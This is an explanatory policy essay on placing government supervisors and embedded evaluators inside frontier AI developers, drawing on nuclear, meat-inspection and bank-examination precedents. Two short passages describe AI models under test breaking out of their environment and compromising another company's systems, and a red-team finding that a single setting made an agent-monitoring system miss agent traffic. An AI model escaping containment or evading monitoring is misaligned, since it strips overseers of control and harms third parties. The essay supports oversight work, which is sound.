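# State supervisors stationed inside AI companies, and the American precedents

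## What it means to station supervisors inside a company

Governments usually monitor companies from outside, through company reports and inspectors' visits. In a few industries, they station people inside the company with a standing right to read its internal records. American nuclear plants, meat plants and large banks all operate under some version of this arrangement. Some researchers, legislators and AI executives now want to extend it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

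An official stationed inside an AI company would have a desk in the office, a badge that opens the doors, and an account with access to much of what employees can read, including safety test results, incident reports, and logs of the AI agents that do the company's own programming and research. The official would not have to request each document separately or go to court for it. Lawyers and regulators describe such rights in various ways, but they can be called "document access" for short. Some officials also hold "stop power", the authority to halt an activity or withhold a permission it needs to continue.

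EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave workspace and company equipment to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The six are not officials, and they are there because Anthropic invited them. They are on-site agents in the broad sense of the term, which covers anyone who works inside a company to watch it on behalf of the state, a court or the public.

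### Reports, audits, inspections and investigations

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies on self-reporting. Enacted in 2025, it chiefly requires developers to publish safety plans and notify the government of critical safety incidents. The company holds the facts and first judges whether an incident must be reported. In July 2026, models under test inside OpenAI broke out of their closed test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It is unclear whether even this incident met SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), which announces a bill to strengthen the law. Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

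An audit brings in an outsider for a limited time, usually to answer a limited question. Illinois, for example, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor once a year. Outside testing of AI has mostly been narrower still. Evaluators received a finished model shortly before its release and probed it through an interface. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise much earlier, while the company is using an unreleased model internally, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo is preparing to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but METR's experience supports it. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents.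 *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and testing a finished model through an interface would not have revealed it.

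Periodic inspection repeats the outside look at intervals, so it can miss what changes between visits. A frontier developer's internal systems change constantly as engineers retrain models and give them new tools and permissions, so a finding from spring may describe a system that no longer exists by autumn. Criminal investigators can see more of a company's files than most auditors can, because subpoenas and search warrants compel disclosure. But unlike supervisors, who can open a file without suspecting an offence, investigators start from suspicion, and they mostly reconstruct the past.

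### Information rights and discretion

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* traces regulatory supervision to the oversight of banks and defines it by two elements, information gathering and discretionary authority. Information gathering means that public servants can read internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at all levels and ask for further data, outside the normal process of investigation. Discretionary authority means that they can judge for themselves how to respond to what they learn, for example by offering informal advice, requiring a change of practice, delaying a product or proceeding to formal enforcement.

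Supervisors' right to demand any relevant information and their discretion depend on each other. A large company produces far more paper than any team of officials can read, so supervisors must use discretion in choosing what to request. This also makes the regime harder to game, because a company can tune its conduct to a fixed questionnaire more easily than to questions it cannot predict. Supervisors also need some power to respond to what they find, since otherwise they could only observe. Discretion over that response gives the company a reason to cooperate, because a bank that obstructs its examiners can expect a deeper and more expensive examination, while a forthcoming bank may get a lighter one.

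Bank supervisors usually examine whether a bank has a sound process for finding and managing its own risks, rather than trying to measure every risk themselves. The bank remains responsible for those risks. Supervisors check the underlying data when a question is especially important or an answer looks inadequate. The equivalent at an AI company would be to review how the developer runs its safety tests, and to repeat a test independently when the result is surprising.

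Wills acknowledges that discretion has drawbacks. Companies may not know in advance how to comply. Officials may act arbitrarily, or so zealously that they block useful products, and officials who hold a company's secrets attract hackers. For these reasons, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the academic article behind Wills's post, reserves supervision for cases where no other form of regulation can achieve the objective and the objective outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion. The article concludes that frontier AI meets both conditions.

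### Continuity, dedication and residence

People often picture intensive regulation as a government inspector with an office at a nuclear plant. That arrangement combines three features that can exist separately: a continuous flow of information, staff who focus on a single firm, and offices on the firm's premises.

Supervision becomes more continuous as it becomes more frequent. Large American banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisory staff spend most of their time reading them. Machines can do some of this work. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices securities brokers and is overseen by a federal agency, collects automated reports of trades and uses algorithms to search them for signs of market manipulation. This is about as continuous as monitoring can be, and it requires no one at the broker's office.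 But it works only on standardised data and will miss irregularities that nobody thought to encode.

A dedicated team of supervisors works on only one firm. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, assigned teams of 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such a team learns the firm's systems and habits, and which employees will answer questions candidly. Both sides also know they will meet again soon, which discourages underhanded behavior.

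Residence is the optional feature. Someone must go and look at a reactor's pumps and valves, but an examiner can read most of a bank's records from anywhere. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has tended to post examiners permanently at large banks. British regulators have tended not to, and still supervise continuously. Working on site also doesn't guarantee access. When METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face incident in July and August 2026, they worked inside OpenAI's offices for six days. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly reach the relevant infrastructure data.

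An AI company's evidence is nearly all digital, which suggests that AI supervisors could work much as the British bank regulators do. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could in principle work remotely, with the same access as a remote employee, but prefer to have them in the company's office, largely for security reasons. Remote work often requires the company to expose credentials over the internet, and an attacker who steals them might get the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up. The company can require on-site evaluators to use its own devices, be escorted and review material in locked rooms. On-site evaluators also get answers faster and can compare what the company tells them with what they see. But they also overhear conversations unrelated to their assignment, which is a drawback for the company.

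The security argument is a good reason for supervisors to read the most sensitive material on site, but not for them to work there all year. For other records, a legal right of access matters more than where supervisors read them.

### Four kinds of on-site agent

Two people who work in the same company office and read the same files may have quite different relationships to the company, depending on who appointed them, who pays them and who receives their findings.

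| Kind | Appointed by | Paid by | Reports to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State employee | A government agency | The agency, often from fees on the industry | The agency | A resident inspector of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at a power plant |
| Evaluator assigned by the state | A public body, from outside specialists | Whoever the statute names | The state, on terms the statute sets | The evaluators in California's AB 1, a bill introduced in December 2026 |
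| Monitor | A prosecutor, agency or court, which selects or approves the person | Usually the company | The prosecutor, agency or court | The compliance team that the US government chose for ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications manufacturer |
| Evaluator invited by the company | The company | Often the company | The company and the public, within agreed limits | METR's team at Anthropic |

Some supervisors are state employees, such as resident inspectors, who have a permanent workplace at the plant they regulate, and examiners, who inspect a bank's affairs and work in dedicated teams at the largest banks. Monitors are usually private individuals, often lawyers. Many work under a deferred prosecution agreement, a settlement in which prosecutors suspend criminal charges and later drop them if the company meets set conditions. "Embedded evaluator" now means an outside AI safety specialist who works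 inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, whether the company or the state chose that specialist.

Knowing who pays a monitor tells you little about whom the monitor answers to. A monitor may bill the company and still have to report every finding to a prosecutor, and a bank pays for its own examiners through fees to the agency that employs them. Payment becomes a problem when the company that pays also selects the evaluator and sets the terms. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Federal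 law gives nuclear inspectors and bank examiners at least the basic right to enter and examine.

The other difference is who controls the findings. METR publishes its assessments of Anthropic, but Anthropic can redact non-public information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to tell readers that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

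*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting evaluators, cites bank supervisors as a precedent. The comparison fits the evaluators' access, which the essay describes as ongoing and "employee-like", but it fits their authority much less well. A bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them, while an invited evaluator has only the powers the company has granted.

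### Whole industries and repeat violators

The American precedents fall into two groups, according to why the on-site agent is there. Nuclear, meat and bank supervision applies to every firm in a class, including firms with spotless records. The hazard of the activity justifies it, a statute authorises it, and it lasts as long as the firm stays in the business. A monitor, by contrast, oversees a single company because of that company's misconduct. The company has typically agreed to the monitor to avoid a trial or a heavier penalty. The monitor's mandate covers the kind of law the company broke and ends on a set date.

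The second justification is strongest against a repeat violator, a company that broke the law again after an earlier penalty, settlement or conviction. Another fine is hard to defend when the last one did not work. ZTE received its government-chosen team after violating an earlier settlement over export controls. Boeing, the aircraft manufacturer, fits both justifications, since federal inspectors work on its factory floor and a separate plan called for a monitor, who never arrived.

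Supervising the whole AI industry requires legislation, but it can begin before any company has done wrong. California's AB 1 takes this approach. According to Bauer-Kahan, it would require every frontier developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development to host state-assigned evaluators, whatever its record. Prosecutors and courts can already impose a monitor on an AI company under existing law, but only if the company has committed an offence, not if it has taken a dangerous but lawful risk.

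Dedicated teams of supervisors are expensive. The United States has been able to afford them because it has only 54 nuclear power plants and only eight banks in the Federal Reserve's most intensive programme. The cost is manageable for AI for now because few companies work at the frontier, but it would not be if hundreds of firms could train dangerous models.

### Regulatory capture

Supervisors who spend years inside a company may come to see things its way. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts toward serving the interests of the firms it oversees. Economists first applied the term to regulators who used their powers to shield established firms from competition, but it now covers any undue leniency.

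Material capture works through money and careers. The standard example is the revolving door, in which officials leave for much better paid jobs at the firms they supervised, and may go easy on those firms beforehand. Cultural capture can happen without the promise of a job. Supervisors meet the firm's staff daily, respect their expertise, perhaps envy their status a little, and gradually adopt their view of which risks are serious and which rules are needlessly detailed.

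All regulators face these pressures, but supervision makes them worse. A captured official who works from a checklist can do limited damage, because others can see whether the official followed it. Supervisors decide what to investigate and how hard to press, and they do much of this in confidence, since firms share secrets more readily with people who keep them. An outsider may be unable to tell a lenient supervisor from one who found nothing wrong. Wills considers the risk particularly acute where firms can pay far more than the public sector, as AI companies can.

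Evaluators whom a company invites in face the same pressures as regulators, but without the protection of a civil service career. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluating organisations to have no frontier AI company as an owner or governor, do no other significant business with such companies and accept no payment that depends on the findings. These conditions address material ties, but cultural capture is harder to address in a contract.

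Bank and nuclear regulators have tried several remedies. Federal law bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work at an institution they supervised. Agencies can also rotate supervisors between firms every few years, move work off the premises, compare how several firms handle the same problem, or give a second agency overlapping responsibility so that a firm has to win over both. Several of these give up part of what on-site supervision was meant to provide. An examiner who rotates out takes away years of knowledge of one bank, and an inspector recalled to headquarters no longer hears what people say in the corridor.

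## Inspectors stationed in nuclear plants and meat plants

The US government stations inspectors in both nuclear plants and meat plants. A slaughterhouse cannot legally run without an inspector, while a reactor may keep running unless the government orders it to stop. Each system has failed badly at a plant where inspectors already knew of the warning signs.

### The resident inspector programme

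The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, used to send inspectors out from five regional offices. According to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), an audit by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, these inspectors spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants and the rest in their offices, preparing inspections and evaluating the results. In June 1974 the government began a two-year trial in which two inspectors moved close to the four reactor sites they covered between them. The commissioners approved a permanent programme after studying the trial in 1977, and the first resident inspectors went to 20 sites in 1978. The NRC wanted to know more about conditions at the plants, check the operators' work independently and respond better to incidents.

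In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident at first slowed the programme, then sped it up. NRC staffing figures show 40 residents on site that September, nine short of the goal, partly because the agency had diverted staff to the accident. The NRC planned to have 157 by the end of the 1980 fiscal year, and according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*, every operating plant had residents by 1981.

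### Offices, access and surprise

Resident inspectors get their daily access from a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70. It requires a plant's owner to open its records and premises to the NRC and to give the resident an office. The NRC's text requires the office to have heat, air conditioning, light, electrical outlets and cleaning. It also requires "visual and acoustic privacy", which allows an employee to raise a concern without colleagues seeing or hearing. The version on CustomsMobile suggests 250 square feet as a guide and makes the NRC responsible for the furniture.

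FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections* gives inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's, once they have shown identification and passed the usual security, radiation and safety controls. The owner must also make sure that employees and contractors do not tell others at the site that an inspector has arrived or is present, unless the inspector asks them to. Everyone at a plant knows that resident inspectors work there, so in practice the ban prevents warnings about when and where they will appear, such as a call from the gate that could give a night shift time to prepare.

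### A resident's work

Residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, walk through the plant and watch staff test or repair important equipment. They also talk to employees about safety concerns and read the plant's corrective action documents, in which staff record problems and how they fixed them. They do some of this work at night and on weekends. Each plant has at least two residents, and in December 2022 the NRC had about 150 in all, including those at fuel factories and reactor construction sites.

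Most resident inspectors live near the plant. To preserve their objectivity, the NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. They can stay at a plant for at most ten years, a limit the commissioners raised from seven in September 2025. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025) explains that the agency was struggling to fill the posts. Seven resident offices fell below 90 percent of their intended staffing that year, according to the NRC's annual metrics. The longer limit eases the shortage but increases the risk of capture.

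A resident cannot order a reactor to shut down. A resident who finds a problem tells the plant's operators, who remain responsible for fixing it, and also tells NRC managers if the problem matters for safety. The agency rates the finding by colour, from green for very low safety significance, through white and yellow, to red for the highest. Every plant receives a standard set of "baseline" inspections, and a white, yellow or red finding generally brings more under the NRC's inspection manual, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026). For serious findings, the NRC can issue an order that modifies, suspends or revokes the plant's licence.

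According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the agency used this power to close a running plant only once in its first 28 years, after finding control room staff asleep on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987. Licence conditions can also force a shutdown without an order. If operators find a leak in the pressure boundary, the barrier that keeps cooling water inside the reactor system, they must shut down within 36 hours. This rule helps only if someone identifies where the leaking water is coming from.

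### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, had two resident inspectors while acid was eating through the top of its reactor vessel, which contains the fuel. The top, called the vessel head, is an 80-ton steel cap bolted in place. Some of the tubes that pass through it had cracked, and cooling water containing boric acid leaked out and corroded the surrounding steel.

In March 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel head. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC's internal review, notes that the discovery came by chance during repairs to the cracked tubes. The acid had removed more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still kept the cooling water in. It was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If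 it had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the plant could have run for another two to 13 months before the vessel head failed.

GAO found that the resident inspectors knew about all the indications of leakage. After a repair in 1999, unexplained leakage from the cooling system ran at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons per minute, up from about 0.06 in earlier years. Workers cleaned boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, although the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust.

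The clearest evidence was a report with photographs of rust-coloured boric acid on the vessel head, which a FirstEnergy official said he had shown to one of the resident inspectors during a refuelling shutdown in 2000. The inspector did not remember the report, and told GAO that he would not have considered the condition significant at the time. The other resident inspector said he might well have read it, but would have assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy's records indicated that it had cleaned the head, but the cleaning was incomplete.

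More access to documents would not have solved this problem, because the residents lacked the specialist knowledge to interpret what they saw and their observations did not reach anyone who could. The NRC itself had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts. Residents, regional officials and headquarters held daily conference calls, but they did not routinely pass on information that seemed unimportant. The NRC's inspector general named poor communication as a primary cause. The regional branch chief who supervised inspection of the vessel head in 2000 said he had been unaware of the leakage problems.

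GAO also blamed the plant's good reputation. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a "good performer", and under the colour system it introduced in 2000, Davis-Besse received only green ratings until workers found the cavity. The regional office concentrated on plants with known problems and left a senior engineering post covering Davis-Besse vacant for long periods. The new system also limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. The unexplained leakage was below the legal limit of one gallon per minute, so inspectors stopped mentioning it in their reports.

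Headquarters then missed a chance to find the damage a few months earlier. Engineers had discovered dangerous cracks in the tubes of a similar reactor in South Carolina, and in August 2001 the NRC asked owners of the most susceptible plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year or justify a delay. Inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel anyway. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down by December but accepted a compromise date in mid-February.

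The NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, so it adapted its guidance for licence amendments. It did not give a rationale for its decision until more than a year later. GAO's consultants found that the NRC's calculation underestimated the risk of an accident, and even the calculated risk was higher than the agency generally accepts.

The NRC thought GAO's account lacked balance, and said regulators must rely heavily on plant owners for complete and accurate information. It also rejected GAO's recommendation to look for early signs of deteriorating safety, because it thought this would draw inspectors into managing the plant. On-site agents need to stay out of management, or the company can blame them for its mistakes. But GAO recommended analysing changes in a plant's performance, which a regulator can do without telling the owner how to run it.

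An internal task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The agency required more thorough examinations of vessel heads and trained its inspectors to recognise the effects of boric acid. The NRC allowed Davis-Besse to restart in March 2004, after a shutdown that cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

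The NRC has recently cut inspections. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed it to make oversight more efficient, and an executive order of May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. In July 2025 the agency instructed its inspectors to check the minimum number of items each procedure allows, instead of an average number. The commissioners approved a broader overhaul in March 2026. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff proposal for the overhaul, estimated that baseline inspection time at a typical site would fall by 38 percent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245.

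The staff based its case on 25 years of improving safety. The annual number of events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, and sudden reactor shutdowns had roughly halved. But the staff acknowledged that inspectors might miss hidden defects and take longer to notice the early signs of declining safety. Nilsen warned in a CNN report, *Trump has undermined the agency...*, that the cuts would let the industry police itself more. Industry-wide trends are a reasonable basis for setting the average amount of inspection, but they cannot identify a plant that is less safe than the rest, and even Davis-Besse had excellent ratings.

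Each plant will keep at least two resident inspectors, and the NRC (2026) describes their role as reinforced. Their baseline work will shrink by 232 hours a year, and they will spend some of that time on inspections that regional specialists used to perform. The agency has some evidence for relying on them. Over ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings under the procedure that checks how well plants find and fix their own problems. Twelve were rated white, and the specialist teams that visited every two years found none of them. NRC staff concluded that residents and regional inspectors were more likely to find significant problems in their everyday work.

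This evidence is weaker for problems that only a specialist would recognise, such as the one at Davis-Besse. Before the overhaul, engineering inspections took an average of 280 hours a year at each site. The staff proposed an annual inspection of 175 hours, but in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) the commissioners decided on one such inspection every three years, or about 58 hours a year. They also told the staff to train resident inspectors for their additional duties.

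The overhaul also raises the threshold for including a problem in a public inspection report. Under the staff's proposal, a problem generally must have had an actual impact, such as disabling safety equipment. A problem that only reduced the safety margin counts as minor. Owners must still correct minor violations, but a similar filter removed the warning signs from the Davis-Besse reports after 2000. Region III, the NRC office that oversaw Davis-Besse, refused to endorse the staff's paper. The NRC has not published the formal objection it received, but the paper says the objection concerned the new threshold. The staff also recommended spending fewer hours on reviews of boric acid corrosion.

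One part of the agency's reorganisation could help with the communication problem. NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* describes a new office that will oversee all four regional administrators and handle lessons from operating experience, including telling the regions about problems found elsewhere. The office will still depend on resident inspectors to report signs that do not look important at the time.

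### No inspector, no slaughter

The Federal Meat Inspection Act of 1906 goes further than nuclear law by making inspection a condition of production. Inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, must examine animals before slaughter and carcasses afterwards. With narrow exceptions, a plant under federal inspection cannot sell meat without an official mark showing that the meat passed. The Act gives inspectors access to every part of the plant, day or night, whether or not it is operating.

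This lets the government halt slaughter without a shutdown order, because slaughter has to stop if FSIS withdraws its inspectors. Federal regulations also allow smaller steps. An inspector can tag a dirty machine to forbid its use, hold back a batch of meat, or slow or stop the line. FSIS can refuse to let the plant apply the official mark to a product, or suspend inspection in part or all of the plant.

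A slaughterhouse in a dispute with its inspectors therefore loses money until they return, which gives it a strong reason to fix the problem quickly. FirstEnergy's reactor, by contrast, kept producing electricity while the company and the NRC negotiated over a shutdown date. It also matters that a meat inspector can stop one machine for an hour without having to justify closing the whole business.

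Inspectors are present throughout operations only at plants that slaughter animals, where they work alongside the line and examine every carcass. At plants that only process meat, for example into sausages or sliced ham, an inspector visits at least once per shift. One inspector may cover several such plants in a day, observing part of the operation, checking cleanliness and reading some of the company's records at each. The plant can keep working after the inspector leaves, and the meat it produces carries the same official mark.

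### Boar's Head

Boar's Head, a large maker of deli meats, ran a processing plant in Jarratt, Virginia. In 2024 the plant's products caused an outbreak of listeriosis, a bacterial infection that is especially dangerous to older people and during pregnancy. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that 61 people in 19 states fell ill and ten of them died.

Inspectors had recorded 69 violations at the plant in the year before it stopped production. They noted mould, insects, dripping condensation and meat residue on surfaces that should have been clean. A federal assessment in 2022 had already found major deficiencies in the plant's condition.

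The inspectors worked for Virginia's agriculture department. Under the Talmadge-Aiken Act of 1962, state employees can carry out federal inspections for FSIS, applying federal rules and the federal mark. They could reject equipment or stop part of the operation themselves, but only FSIS officials could suspend inspection at the whole plant. Closing the plant would therefore have required state employees to report the pattern to federal officials, or federal officials to notice it themselves.

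The pattern was easy to miss because inspectors closed each violation separately. An inspector who found a dirty surface wrote a noncompliance record and could close it once the company had cleaned the surface and described what it had done. Each problem looked solved, although similar ones kept appearing. FSIS can suspend inspection immediately if insanitary conditions make meat unsafe, or after a warning if violations keep recurring. But no set number of violations triggers a suspension, so someone has to read the records together and conclude that the company's whole approach to sanitation has failed.

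An automatic trigger would make this less dependent on one official's judgement. For example, a fifth violation of the same kind within three months could send the case to a senior official, who would have to suspend inspection or explain in writing why not. But inspectors who want to avoid a confrontation might hesitate to record the fifth violation.

FSIS suspended inspection at Jarratt at the end of July 2024, after investigators linked the plant to the outbreak. Boar's Head announced in September that it would close the plant indefinitely. In its review, published in January 2025, FSIS blamed the company's inadequate sanitation. It had already announced broader testing for Listeria, weekly checks of risk factors at plants that make ready-to-eat meat, and closer oversight of inspections by state employees.

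## Examiners inside the largest banks

Inspectors at a nuclear or meat plant can look at what they are there to check, but bank examiners want to know how likely a bank is to fail, which nobody can observe directly. Tarullo oversaw bank supervision as a Federal Reserve governor after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, he writes that an environmental agency can measure the pollution leaving a factory, but no banking agency could enforce a rule that limits a bank's risk of failure to 1 percent.

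Bank rules therefore rely on substitutes, mainly minimum levels of capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and liquidity (the cash and easily sold assets that cover withdrawals). Banks can satisfy these rules while defeating their purpose. Early international rules required no capital for credit lines, which are promises to lend on demand, if they lasted up to a year, so banks wrote many that lasted just under a year. Later rules covered all committed lines. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer "uncommitted" lines while informally assuring customers that they will honour them. Banks don't formally report these arrangements to regulators, so someone has to be inside the bank to notice them.

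Three federal agencies share this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks and some state-chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. JPMorgan Chase, for example, has OCC examiners in its main bank and a Federal Reserve team supervising the parent company.

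### How a dedicated team works

For much of the year, a dedicated team monitors the bank by reading its risk reports and internal audits and meeting the managers who produce them. When something needs closer study, the team carries out a targeted examination of a single business or control, such as how the bank values commercial property. Agencies also run "horizontal" examinations, which compare how several banks handle the same problem.

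Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC from 2021 to 2025, describes how examinations work in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). An examination can take up to a dozen people six to 12 weeks. They request information, discuss with the bank what it means, ask for more, and then draft and redraft a report with evidence for each conclusion. This makes it hard to cut corners, but also to deal with a small problem quickly. Agencies plan their examinations once a year, and most priorities carry over from the previous year.

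If examiners find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding that the bank is expected to address. The bank responds with a plan and a timetable, and examiners check the work before closing the finding. Most supervisory communications are not legally binding, but Tarullo says they usually change what the bank does.

Before 2008, each team had considerable freedom to set its own standards. Hsu says this led teams to treat banks inconsistently, and that many teams believed their own bank was above average. The Federal Reserve responded by standardising the teams' work and creating committees to review their conclusions. This made supervision more consistent but slower.

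### Ratings and penalties

Supervisors generally rate each bank once a year. Under the main system, CAMELS, they give scores from 1 (best) to 5 for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, along with an overall score. The Federal Reserve uses a separate system for large holding companies.

A bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance and may need permission to change its directors or senior managers. A 1999 law allowed commercial and investment banks to share an owner, but only if the group's insured banks were "well managed", which it defined as a rating of 1 or 2 or the equivalent. Agencies can also refuse to approve a merger because of concerns about management. Tarullo notes that banks can become much more diligent about old supervisory complaints while waiting for a merger decision.

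Supervisors once had fewer options. Under the national banking laws of the 1860s, the OCC's main formal sanction was to close a bank, which it could do only if the bank had broken a statutory requirement. Closing banks over modest breaches would have reduced lending, so examiners relied on persuasion and the distant threat of closure. In 1966, Congress gave the agencies intermediate powers to order banks to stop unsafe practices and to remove responsible officials. It added fines in 1978. Like a meat inspector's tag on a single machine, these powers let supervisors act on a problem without closing the whole business.

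### Access to files and lawyers

Section 481 of title 12 of the US Code gives examiners of national banks the power "to make a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers and agents under oath. A further provision, reproduced by the Federal Reserve, extends these powers to the bank's affiliates, including their directors and employees.

Attorney-client privilege normally lets a client keep confidential legal advice out of court. A company that shows such advice to the government usually loses this protection against everyone else too. The law firm K&L Gates cites a 2012 appeals court decision that disclosure to the government waives privilege "as to the world at large". Under that rule, a bank that showed examiners a memo about a possible legal violation might later have to give it to shareholders suing the bank.

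Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged information to a banking agency in the course of supervision does not waive the privilege against anyone else. The bank can therefore show its supervisor a privileged document and still withhold it from a private plaintiff.

Lawyers disagree about whether a bank has to hand over privileged material. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It?* advises that bank regulators can interview in-house lawyers in full and examine their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* takes the opposite view. Section 1828(x) governs the consequences of sharing a document, not the duty to share it, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement. But it removes one of the best reasons to refuse. Without a similar law, company lawyers in another industry would probably withhold many of the most useful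 documents from on-site agents.

### Secrecy

Banking agencies treat examination reports, ratings and findings as confidential. The information belongs to the agency, so a bank generally cannot publish even its own rating. *18 USC 1906* (OpenJurist) makes it a crime for an examiner to disclose borrowers' names or loan collateral without authority. A separate bank examination privilege can keep regulators' opinions and internal deliberations out of lawsuits.

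Besides encouraging bankers to be candid, secrecy can prevent a panic, because a leaked warning that a bank was short of cash could cause the withdrawals the examiners feared. But it leaves outsiders with little evidence about whether supervision works. Tarullo says the public usually sees how a bank was supervised only after it has failed. Since 1991, the supervising agency's inspector general has had to investigate and report on any failure that causes a material loss to the deposit insurance fund, and nearly all of these reports have concerned small banks. They also leave out the banks that supervisors saved, and decisions that seemed reasonable at the time can look foolish once a bank has failed.

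### Does supervision make banks safer?

Supervisors pay more attention to banks that already worry them, so comparing closely supervised banks with others does not answer this question. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser avoided this problem in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) by using the Federal Reserve's division of the country into 12 districts. Records of supervisors' hours showed that the largest banks in each district received extra attention, even after accounting for their size, complexity and risk. A bank among the five largest in its district could therefore receive more attention than a similar bank that ranked lower in a district with larger banks.

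The researchers matched such banks and compared them. The top-ranked banks had less risky loans, less volatile results and smaller setbacks in industry downturns, yet they did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This is fairly good evidence against the common complaint that closer supervision makes banks safer only by holding them back.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines a sudden weakening in the supervision of savings and loan associations, which specialised in home mortgages. In 1983 the regional office that supervised associations in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and only 11 of its 48 supervisory employees moved with it. The associations had done nothing to cause this loss of experienced staff, so the move served as a natural experiment. Associations in the affected district went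 on to take more risk than similar institutions elsewhere. The region's oil and property bust later in the decade makes it harder to isolate the effect of the move on eventual losses.

Tarullo cites the second study as evidence that on-site examination makes supervision more effective. But neither study compares examiners stationed permanently inside a bank with equally experienced examiners who visit. The first measures the effect of extra attention, and the second measures the effect of losing most of an office's staff. Tarullo concludes from the wider research that supervision has made the banking system safer, but he doubts that it reliably catches serious weaknesses at banks that comply with the rules.

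### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The trades came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Other traders nicknamed the London employee behind the trades the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank at the time, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had its own team.

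A Senate subcommittee reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the portfolio had roughly tripled in the first three months of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion. In January the office had adopted a new model that cut its estimate of possible losses by about half. Even so, the office exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in four months.

The bank told the OCC in January that the office had exceeded a limit and that the new model would substantially reduce its measured risk, but the OCC did not investigate. Some of the office's regular reports then stopped arriving, and examiners did not ask for them until April, when newspapers reported on the trades. The subcommittee also found that the bank had omitted important information about the portfolio from its reports to the OCC.

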